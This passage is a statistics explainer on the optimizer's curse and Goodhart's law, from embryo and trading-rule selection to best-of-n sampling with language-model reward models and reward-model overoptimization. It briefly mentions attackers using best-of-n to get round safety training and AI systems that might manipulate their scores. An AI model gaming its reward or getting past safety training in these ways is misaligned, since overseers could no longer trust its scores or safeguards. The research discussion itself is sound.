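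*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, if the prior is right, choosing the highest revised estimate never does worse on average than choosing the highest raw estimate. It does better whenever the two rules sometimes pick options with different expected values.

### Where the priors come from

The main objection to this correction is that it needs a prior, and for many real decisions nobody has a good one. Ben-Haim, an engineer who works on decisions under severe uncertainty, raises the problem in his lecture notes. titotal points out, among other practical obstacles, that we observe only the spread of estimates, which mixes true differences with errors. The size of the errors is just as hard to find out. Errors may also be correlated, the tails may not be normal, and follow-up studies may already have removed some of the overestimate.

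The revised estimate can depend heavily on the choice of prior. In the running example, with a winning score of 6.5 and an error SD of 1.73, the revised estimate is 1.6 if σ is 1, but 0.5 if σ is 0.5 and 3.7 if σ is 2. Analysts who can only guess σ to within a factor of two therefore can't put much trust in the revised estimate.

One reply is that taking the estimates at face value also amounts to assuming a prior. As the assumed spread of true values grows, α approaches 1 and the revised estimate approaches the raw one. So a chooser who makes no correction is acting as if the true values were spread so widely that the errors hardly matter, which is seldom plausible. But the chooser still needs a good prior, because a poor one may remove very little of the bias. Suppose someone flips each of a thousand fair coins ten times, and starts with a prior on which every long-run frequency of heads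 between 0 and 1 is equally likely. There is a 62% chance that at least one coin lands heads all ten times. The raw estimate of such a coin's frequency of heads is 1, the revised estimate is 0.92, and the true figure is 0.5.

A large pool can supply much of the missing information. If we know how big the errors are, perhaps because we have measured some candidates twice, we can estimate the variance of the true values by subtracting the variance of the errors from that of the scores. In the running example, the scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 3, which leaves 1 for the true values. With the thousand coins, the numbers of heads would vary about as much as chance alone predicts, so the estimated spread of true frequencies would be close to zero and the correction would pull the estimate for the luckiest coin back to nearly 0.5. Statisticians call this a hierarchical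 model. Smith and Winkler used one, as did Gelman's group. It works only if the candidates are related enough for the others to be informative about the winner.

Priors can also come from past cases. *Let’s Take About 15% Of The Top There* (2025) builds one from earlier medical trials in the database of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It takes each trial's z-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and approximates the distribution of these values by a normal distribution with an SD of 2.32. Using this distribution as the prior for a new trial reduces the new estimate by about 15%. But the observed z-values include random error with an SD of 1. Removing this error leaves an SD of 2.09 for the true effects, and the reduction becomes 19%. The post concedes that the real distribution has fatter tails than the normal.

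A second, independent measurement avoids the need for a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a chooser who has two unbiased estimates of every option's value, and uses the first set to pick a winner and the second to estimate the winner's value. The errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, so they still average zero for the winner. Machine learning developers do the same when they choose a model on one set of data and report its accuracy on another. The reported accuracy is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if they look at the second set while choosing.

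Splitting the data makes selection less accurate, because each half is noisier than the whole. In the running example, halving the data doubles the error variance to 6 and lowers the winner's expected true value from 1.6 to 1.2. It's often more efficient to select with all the data and then measure only the winner again. The new score would average 1.6, and the chooser would learn roughly how much of the first score was luck.

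The charity evaluator GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, partly because of these difficulties. It argues that its close scrutiny of each programme already reduces the problem. It does adjust some estimates for weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the case for them rests almost entirely on follow-ups of one experiment. titotal warns that a further correction could adjust for the same luck twice, but doubts that examining each programme separately deals with the bias from choosing among them.

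These replies work well for drug trials, job applicants and other cases with many comparable candidates or the chance to measure again. They help much less with a handful of unusual projects whose results may not be known for decades. Estimates for such projects deserve a large discount, but its exact size will mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. Some people prefer to look for options that do well under several different models. This can expose an estimate that depends on one doubtful assumption, but several models can also favour an option by chance.

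### Why the top scorer is seldom the best candidate

In the running example, the best of the thousand candidates has a true value of about 3.2. To reach the typical winning score of 6.5, it would need an error of about 3.2, or 1.9 SDs, which happens about 3% of the time. About 150 candidates have true values between 1 and 2.5. Each of them needs a larger error to reach that score, but there are so many that one of them often gets it. A direct calculation gives the top scorer about a 4% chance of having the highest true value.

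The chance that the top scorer is truly the best falls as the pool grows. With the same correlation of 0.5, the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better one 67% of the time, but the top scorer of a million is the best only about 0.4% of the time. The typical winner's true value still rises, from the top 5% of the population in a pool of a thousand to the top 0.8% in a pool of a million. But the number of candidates better than it also rises, from about 50 to about 7,500.

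People often describe this effect as "the tails come apart". On a graph of score against true value, a large, normally distributed pool forms an ellipse. Unless the correlation is perfect, the ellipse's highest point, which has the top score, is not the point farthest to the right, which has the greatest true value. The effect is weaker when the score tracks true value closely, but it is still present. In titotal's first simulation, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with true value, and the top scorer was the best of the 30 programmes in only a narrow majority of runs.

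When all the scores are equally reliable, the top scorer is still more likely than any other candidate to be the best, although its chance is small. If a second test is possible, it makes sense to give it to several of the leading candidates, because the order among them is largely luck.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is a practical case in which n is small and the score is weak. Clinics that offer it give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The formula ρσM_n applies here too, because it needs only the correlation between score and trait, whatever the source of the error.

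Let σ be the trait's SD in the population and r² the share of its variance that the score explains. As in the plant-breeding example, only about half of the genetic variance lies among siblings, so the score distinguishes between embryos less well than between strangers. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is r·σ·M_n/√2. For height, with an SD of about 6 cm and a score that explains a quarter of the variance, the gain is 2.5 cm with five embryos, 3.3 cm with ten and only 5.3 cm with a hundred. For IQ, with an SD of 15 and a score that explains 5% of the variance, five embryos give a gain of about 2.8 points.

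*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) reached similar figures using theory, simulations and data from real families. It estimated an average gain of about 2.5 cm in height or 2.5 IQ points, with wide uncertainty for any particular child. It also looked at large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

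By the same formula, if better genetic data doubled the share of variance that a score explains, the gain would rise by a factor of 1.41. Going from five embryos to ten raises it by a factor of 1.32, and going from ten to twenty by a factor of only 1.21.

### Choosing among trading rules

Investors often backtest a trading rule, meaning they test it on past prices. A common score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A computer can test thousands of rules in a day, and the best result will look good even if every rule is worthless.

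David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado (2014) proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. They estimate how high the best Sharpe ratio would be, on average, if none of the rules had any skill. With N independent trials, this is roughly M_N times the SD of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. They compare the winner's Sharpe ratio with this benchmark instead of zero. They also adjust for the length of the record and for returns that aren't normal, since occasional large losses make a Sharpe ratio less reliable.

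In their example, an analyst tries 100 rules and finds one with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years of daily returns. The ratios across the trials have an SD of 0.71, so the best of 100 worthless rules would average about 1.8. The returns are skewed towards large losses, which puts the standard error of the winner's ratio at about 0.55. The winner's ratio is 4.5 standard errors above zero, which looks almost impossible to explain by luck. But it is only 1.3 standard errors above 1.8, which gives a confidence level of 90%, short of the usual 95%. If the analyst had found the same rule after 46 trials, it would just have reached 95%.

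This method needs no prior for the skill of trading rules, but it needs an accurate count of the trials. The benchmark will be too low if the analyst reports only the winner or forgets the rules that failed early, and too high if near-copies of one rule are counted as separate trials. The method tests whether the winner did better than luck would explain, but doesn't estimate how much the rule will earn.

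The embryo formula and the backtest benchmark both assume roughly normal errors. With heavy-tailed errors, the real share of the winning score can shrink as the pool grows.

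## When does harder selection make the true outcome worse?

When true values and errors are normal and independent, a larger pool raises the winner's true value, even if most of the winning score is luck. Harder selection lowers it only if the candidates with the highest scores are worse, on average, than those with slightly lower scores. The simplest case of this is a pool that mixes two kinds of candidate.

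### Good candidates score higher, but bad ones vary more

Suppose each candidate is either good or bad, like a right or wrong answer to a maths problem. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with mean μ_g and SD σ_g for good candidates, and a lower mean μ_b but a larger SD σ_b for bad ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compares the highest-scoring good candidate with the highest-scoring bad one, because whichever scores higher is selected.

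Using the rough estimate √(2 ln n) for the maximum, the best good candidate scores about μ_g + σ_g√(2 ln n) and the best bad one about μ_b + σ_b√(2 ln n). The best bad score starts lower but climbs faster. The two are equal when √(2 ln n) = (μ_g − μ_b)/(σ_b − σ_g), and solving for n gives the crossover

n* ≈ exp((μ_g − μ_b)² / (2(σ_b − σ_g)²)).

Suppose the means are 1 apart and the good scores have an SD of 1. If the bad scores have an SD of 1.5, n* is about 7. With an SD of 1.25 it is about 3,000, and with 1.1 it is about 5 × 10^21.

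Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact best number of draws. The formula also ignores the share of good candidates in the pool. For a pool that is half good and half bad, a direct calculation gives these figures:

| | Bad scores with SD 1.5 | Bad scores with SD 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover n* from the formula | 7 | 3,000 |
| Draws at which a good winner is most likely | about 5 (65%) | about 30 (74%) |
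| Draws at which the chance is back to 50% | about 60 | about 45,000 |

With an SD of 1.25, the best number of draws is about a hundredth of n*, but the true outcome declines slowly after that. A good candidate is still selected 67% of the time with a thousand draws and 32% with a million. The best bad score also takes more draws to match the best good score than the formula predicts, because √(2 ln n) overstates the maximum. A score of 5 is four SDs above the mean for both kinds of candidate, so one in 31,600 of each kind exceeds it, and the two best scores become equal only after tens of thousands of draws.

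Far out in the tail, a difference in spread matters more than a difference in means. The logarithm of a normal density with mean μ and SD σ is −s²/(2σ²) + sμ/σ², plus terms that don't depend on the score s. The mean appears only in the second term, which grows in proportion to s, while the first grows with s². Raising the SD of a standard normal to 1.1 makes a draw above 5 about ten times as likely, while raising its mean by 0.1 makes it only 1.7 times as likely. For a draw above 10, the two factors are about 6,400 and 2.7.

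Small pools behave differently because they seldom reach the tail. Going from one draw to two helps if a random good candidate outscores a random bad one more than half the time, which for normal scores means μ_g > μ_b. The SDs decide what happens in very large pools, so there are four typical patterns:

| | Good scores have the larger SD | Bad scores have the larger SD |
|---|---|---|
| **Good scores have the higher mean** | selection keeps helping | selection helps, then harms |
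| **Bad scores have the higher mean** | selection harms, then helps | selection keeps harming |

If the SDs are equal, the top scorer eventually comes from the kind with the higher mean. Yano and colleagues also prove a version for other distributions, assuming independent draws, a fixed share of good candidates, and scores whose maxima approach one of the three limiting shapes. In that version, the top scorer eventually comes from the kind with the heavier upper tail almost every time. A heavy-tailed score is therefore harmless if its extreme values come mostly from good candidates.

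### Only the top of the ranking counts

The same reasoning works when true value can take many levels. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes those who outscore 99% of the base distribution. The quantile of the best of n draws has density nu^(n−1), so the winner's expected true value is

V_n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight in this identity moves towards u = 1. With 69 draws, the winner has about a 50% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the identity to prove that V_n has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V_n either does the same or falls from the start. If Q never falls, more draws never lower V_n.

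Most measures of a score's quality average over the whole pool, so they can miss a fall in the true outcome among the top 1%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with only five possible outputs and no tails, where the average true reward without selection is 0.31. One flawed score overrates two rare, poor outputs. As selection by this score gets harder, the true reward first rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the choice settles on one of those two outputs. A second flawed score has the same largest error, 0.9, but overrates an output that is already common, and selecting by it lowers the true reward from the start.

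With a fixed list of possible outputs, very hard selection always ends at the output with the highest score. If that output is bad, the rarer it is, the longer selection appears to work as the number of draws grows. An output with probability 1 in 10,000 will rarely appear in a hundred draws, but it will probably appear in a million and be selected.

### Errors that are independent of the true value

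For a score with a continuous error, the shape of the error's tail decides where hard selection ends. Gui and colleagues assume that true values lie in a bounded range, that values close to the top of the range have some probability, and that the error is independent of the true value. The error must also have a density that is positive everywhere, and the steepness of its logarithm must approach a limit far out in the tail. There are then three cases:

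- With normal errors, the winner's expected true value keeps rising towards the highest possible value.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it rises to a plateau between the average and the highest possible value.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law, it eventually returns to the average of the unselected candidates.

Suppose that half the candidates have a true value of 1 and half a true value of 0, and that one of them scores 20. Its error is 19 if its true value is 1, and 20 if its true value is 0. The score is therefore evidence for the higher value only to the extent that an error of 19 is more likely than an error of 20. With normal errors of SD 1, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely. With Laplace errors of SD 1, it is 4.1 times as likely, and the ratio would be the same for any higher score. With Student's t errors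 with three degrees of freedom, which look roughly normal in the middle but have power-law tails, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

| Score | Chance that the candidate is good, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 68% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 80% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 80% | 51% |

When the error distribution has a heavy tail, an enormous score is most likely the result of one enormous error. A slightly larger error is almost as likely, so the true value barely affects the probability of such a score, and the score provides almost no evidence about the true value.

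Gui and colleagues calculate the best number of draws for this pool when the errors follow a Student's t distribution. It is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five, so the peak comes earlier when the tails are heavier. With three degrees of freedom, the winner is good about 72% of the time at the peak. By their formula for large pools, this falls to about 58% at a thousand draws and 52% at 100,000, which is only slightly better than a random pick.

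A higher overall correlation between score and true value can raise the peak in the winner's expected true value or delay the fall that follows, but it does not prevent the fall. Heavy-tailed errors can cause this fall even when they are rare. Suppose one score in a million has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have normal errors. With a thousand draws, the rare errors change the winner's expected true value by at most 0.1% of the range of true values. With enough draws, nearly all winners have heavy-tailed errors, and the winner's expected true value returns to the average.

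### True values with no upper limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, drop the assumption that true value is bounded. They look at all candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise, instead of taking the best of n. They still assume that error and true value are independent, and they prove two results.

The first result concerns heavy-tailed errors. As the threshold t rises, the average true value above it returns to the average of the whole pool if three conditions hold. The true value must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. The tail of the true value must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.

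The proof divides the possible true values into four ranges. Very low values contribute little because they would need an even larger error to reach the threshold. Moderate values keep nearly the same relative frequencies after passing the threshold, because the error's tail is so flat. A fairly large true value combined with a fairly large error is less likely than one very large error. True values near the threshold are too rare to matter, because the true value has a lighter tail than the error.

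The second result requires that the errors have a tail thinner than every exponential, as a normal distribution does, and that the true value have a finite mean and no upper limit. The average true value of the options above the threshold then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Laplace errors fall between these two conditions, but we can work out a simple case. If true values are normal with mean 0 and SD 1, and the errors are Laplace with SD 1, the average true value levels off at 1.41. So the same three cases occur as for bounded true values, except that the average true value grows without limit where it would have approached the highest possible value.

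El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also assume independence in most of their results. They study how well score and true value correlate within the top fraction of scores when true values follow uniform, normal or power-law distributions. If true value and error both follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1 as this fraction shrinks, so extreme scores become excellent evidence of true value. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative and then approaches zero.

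A falling correlation does not by itself show that selection does harm. With normal errors and an overall correlation of 0.5, as in the running example, the correlation within the top 1% of scores is only about 0.18, mainly because those scores are so similar. Yet the average true value of that group is 1.33 SDs above the mean, and rises further as selection gets harder.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse the case where the true value is uniformly distributed and the error is log-normal. Their numerical results suggested that the true value rises, falls and then rises again as selection gets harder, though they warned that the computation might be unreliable. The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case and implies that the true value must eventually return to its average, so any second rise can't last.

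### A penalty for moving away from the base distribution

Developers of language models often try to limit this kind of damage by penalising changes to the model's distribution of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the model to get high scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. They also apply a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

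Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, the average score can be made arbitrarily high with arbitrarily little KL divergence from that model. They do this by shifting a small amount of probability onto answers with enormous scores.

In a power law where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², the average score is 2 and the probability of a score above 1,000 is one in a million. Raising that probability to 1% increases the average to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the probability of a score above a million from one in 10^12 to one in 100,000 increases the average by the same amount, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. Extreme scores are common enough in a heavy tail that making them more common requires little KL divergence.

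In the second version, the new model behaves differently only once in 100,000 answers, so the average true value hardly changes if true value is light-tailed. The argument requires a heavy-tailed score, a light-tailed true value and, as the theorem is stated for language models, a score that depends only on the finished answer. The error doesn't have to be independent of the true value.

The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues point out that ordinary training with a KL penalty could instead lead to a large divergence and a high true value. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed score rules out this particular failure.

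When the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, they conclude that weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. This happens because the best model under the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its score. The score is true value plus error, so this factor splits into a part for each, and independence means the error part doesn't affect the distribution of true values. But the argument needs tails thinner than every exponential, because with an exponential tail, the penalised score has no upper limit once the penalty is weak enough, so there is no best model.

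### When bad candidates have larger errors

In these theorems, extreme selection can at worst bring the winner's true value back to the average when errors are independent of the true value. For the winner to be worse than a random pick, the errors must depend on the true value.

Gui and colleagues show that harder selection can make the true outcome worse even with normal errors, if the SD of the error depends on the true value. Suppose true values are bounded, and the error at each true value is normal with a mean of 0 and an SD that varies smoothly and is largest at one true value. As selection becomes more extreme, the winner's true value approaches that value. This extends the contest between good and bad candidates from two levels to many. If the worst candidates have the largest errors, extreme selection picks the worst candidates. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this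 case, 512 draws were enough to make the winner worse than a random pick.

For example, suppose the error is proportional to the size of the true value, and true values range from −2 to 1. The errors are largest at −2, so the winner's true value ends up near −2. An employer might face a similar problem if experienced applicants all interview about as well as they work, while inexperienced applicants' marks depend heavily on whether they happened to prepare for the right questions. Among thousands of applicants, the highest marks could go to lucky, inexperienced ones.

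Kwa and colleagues give a milder example. True value is normal with mean 0 and SD 1. Candidates whose true value is within one SD of the mean have normal errors with variance 4, and the others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of true value and never has a heavy tail. Yet the average true value of the selected candidates doesn't grow without limit as selection gets harder, because the highest scores come from the candidates with errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1. Among the candidates with errors, those with a true value near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach an extreme score, and large normal errors become rare so quickly that these candidates make up nearly all of the highest scorers.

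Harder selection can make the true outcome worse even when the errors have the same variance at every level of true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value has no lower limit and the errors always have the same variance and a mean of zero, but follow power laws with slightly heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection gets harder, the expected true value falls without limit, and checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

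Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases of dependence in detail. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal, with any correlation between them. If the true value has the larger variance, harder selection raises it without limit. This condition is stricter than necessary. By their formula, the same result holds whenever the variance of the true value plus its covariance with the error is positive.

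If that sum is negative, selection does harm from the start. Suppose the true value has an SD of 1, the error an SD of 2, and the correlation between them is −0.75. Then the expected true value falls by 0.25 for each one-unit increase in the score. But the correlation between score and true value is −0.35 in the whole pool, so even a modest sample would reveal the problem. If the true value and the error are jointly normal, a score that works in ordinary cases can't fail at the top.

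In the paper's second case, the true value has an exponential distribution, so it can't fall below zero. The error follows a power law overall, but its size depends on the true value, and the largest errors occur when the true value is close to zero. As selection becomes extreme, the true value of the selected option therefore approaches zero. It does so faster when the error's overall tail is lighter, because an error of a given large size then requires a true value even closer to zero.

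So the result depends on which candidates have the largest errors, and the tail of the errors in the whole pool isn't enough to predict it.

### The forms of Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers often discuss these failures under the name Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

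**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because a score correlates imperfectly with true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart. With independent normal errors, the winner's true value is on average lower than its score, but harder selection still raises that true value.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between score and true value no longer holds. In the pool of good and bad candidates, for example, higher scores indicate better candidates up to a point and worse ones beyond it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

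Heavy-tailed independent errors share features of both the regressional and extremal forms: the cause is ordinary random error, but the relationship between score and true value changes at the highest scores. *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian reasoning deals with the regressional form, and in principle it works here too. The Bayesian correction leaves equally reliable candidates in the same order when errors are normal, but with the Student's t errors in the example above, it ranks a candidate who scores 2 (a 75% chance of being good) ahead of one who scores 20 (55%). A chooser who ranks by these corrected values gains on average from every extra draw. But the correction requires knowing the shape of the error's tail, and an ordinary sample contains very few cases from it.

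**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the score and the true value are correlated, but raising the score does not raise the true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. More informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. In an experiment that measures only scores and quality, this would look much like regressional Goodhart.

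**Adversarial Goodhart**, one of the four forms summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), occurs when someone tries to game the score. The theorems on error tails don't cover this, because they assume that candidates come from a fixed distribution. Applicants who know how an employer marks interviews can prepare for the marks, which can make large errors more common than when the employer tested the method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its results might stop holding once AI systems can manipulate their scores.

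### Screening billions of molecules

In virtual screening for drug discovery, a docking program estimates how well each molecule in a library would fit a target protein, and chemists then make and test some of the highest-ranked ones. Libraries have grown from millions of molecules to billions. The docking score is only a rough guide to whether a molecule will bind.

Some molecules may score well only because of flaws in the scoring method. If these artefacts are rare, a small library may contain none that outscore the real binders. A library of billions of molecules contains many more artefacts, and if their scores are more extreme than those of real binders, they are concentrated among the top ranks. Similarly, in the five-output example, a rare output with a large error matters only once the search is big enough to find it.

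Artefacts are less of a problem for chemists than they would be in best-of-n selection, because chemists can test many high-ranking molecules instead of relying on the top scorer. Suppose 80 of the hundred highest-ranked molecules were artefacts and 20 were real binders, in random order. Testing all hundred would find the 20 binders, while testing only the top one would fail 80% of the time.

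## What happens when language models pick the best of N answers?

A language model writes with some randomness, so it usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a prompt independently, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

The model doesn't change, so a developer can raise or lower n at any time, and a larger n only requires generating more answers. If a task has an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, the check can replace the reward model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention two other uses in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*: Meta trained its Llama 2 model on winners of best-of-n selection, and attackers use best-of-n to get round a model's safety training.

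With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time. A fault in the reward model that affects only the top 1% of scores can therefore determine the winner nearly half the time.

### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection on a model's answers by the KL divergence between the winners and ordinary answers. For best-of-n they use the formula

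KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The score quantile u has density 1 for ordinary answers and n·u^(n−1) for the best of n. The logarithm of the ratio between the winners' density and the ordinary density is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

In natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.19 for two answers, 3.2 for 64, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. In bits, the divergence for large n is about 1.44 less than log2 n, the measure of optimisation pressure used so far.

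The formula is exact if scores never tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it is only an upper bound, because a common answer covers a range of quantiles, and moving the winner within that range doesn't change what the system returns. Many earlier papers had treated the formula as exact before Beirami and colleagues proved the bound.

In the simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them higher. With ten draws, the formula gives a divergence of 1.40, but the true value is 0.69. With a thousand draws, the formula gives 5.9, but the true value is still 0.69, or ln 2. It can't go any higher because the system already returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time. In general, the true divergence levels off at ln(1/ε), where ε is the probability that the model writes the top-scoring answer in a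 single draw.

For long answers, the formula is usually close to the true value. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With a thousand draws and a δ of one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002. For multiple-choice questions or short numerical answers, the formula can be far too high.

The divergence doesn't measure whether the answers got better. If every answer has its own fixed score, the divergence is the same whether those scores track quality or are arbitrary. The win rate, the chance that the selected answer outscores a fresh one, has the same limitation because it compares only scores. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most n/(n + 1), which is 98% for 64 answers.

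### Having a right answer and picking it

When a problem has a right answer, the system succeeds only if at least one of the N answers is right and it picks a right one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call the share of problems with at least one right answer among those sampled *coverage*. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of models and found that coverage often kept rising up to the largest number they tried.

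Some models improved greatly with more attempts. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. The 57% probably includes many lucky guesses, because only the final result had to be correct. None of the Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

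When an automatic check picks the answer, higher coverage means more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same software tools, fixed 26.7% for $51. But the same tests both picked the successful attempts and defined success, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests.

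Most of the gain from sampling many answers disappears without an automatic way to check them. Brown and colleagues tested this on 128 problems from the MATH dataset, using answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They selected an answer either with a reward model or by majority vote, which returns the most common final answer.

| | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
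| Problems with at least one right answer | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Problems solved by the selection method that gained most | 40.5% | 41.4% |

Generating a hundred times as many answers produced at least one right answer for nearly every problem, but the share of problems for which the selected answer was right rose by less than one percentage point. Majority voting levels off because the vote settles on the model's most common answer, and more votes don't change the result. A reward model has to score a rare right answer above thousands of wrong ones on the problems that only a large pool can solve.

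Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but right answers score 2 points higher on average. A pool of 10,000 answers then contains about ten right ones. The best of these scores 3.54 on average, while the best wrong answer scores 3.85. With 100,000 answers, the averages are 4.51 for the best right answer and 4.38 for the best wrong one. The best right answer therefore starts to outscore the best wrong one, on average, only when the pool is about a hundred times larger than the one that first makes a right answer likely.

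This is a favourable case, because the scores of right and wrong answers have the same spread. Yano and colleagues prove that when an imperfect reward model gives normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only roughly as an inverse power of n, even when right answers eventually win. By contrast, the chance that none of the n answers is right falls exponentially.

### The rise and fall of a synthetic reward

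The selection results on MATH levelled off but did not get worse. The best-known evidence that results can get worse comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Measuring such a decline requires an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true value.

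The researchers used the gold model to score both answers in 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used a small model to pick the highest-scoring of n answers and recorded that answer's gold score. As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

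They described the gold score by the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here R is the gain over an unselected answer, α sets how fast R rises at first, and β sets how strongly the harm builds up. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 answers, for example, the gain would not fall to zero until about five million. A developer who samples somewhat too many answers therefore wastes computing power long before the selected answer becomes worse than an unselected one.

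The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000 and reported accurate predictions, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the curve can't hold indefinitely, because it eventually falls without limit, whereas with enough draws, selection from a finite set of possible answers settles on the top-scoring one. The horizontal axis is also uncertain at the far end, because the researchers calculated the KL divergence with a formula that gives only an upper bound. With 60,000 draws, the bound on that formula's error is small only if every answer has a probability well below one in seven billion.

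Larger reward models did better. As their size increased, α and β changed smoothly and the harm built up more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size ranked answers little better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, probably because its ordinary answers were already better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

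They also used reinforcement learning to train the writer to get high scores from the small reward models. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following the curve d(α − β ln d). Training needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when their gold scores were plotted against the small model's score, though training reached a higher peak. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping the training early and didn't improve the best gold score for a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

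If the errors had been normal and independent of the true value, the gold score would never have fallen. The OpenAI researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the answers were unlike those in the reward model's training data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

The experiment's main weakness is that no human judged the answers. The gold model was trained on human preferences but has its own errors, so a high gold score may not mean a good answer. The small models also had the same type of architecture as the gold model, and their errors may resemble its errors more than a person's. In that case, the experiment would underestimate the harm.

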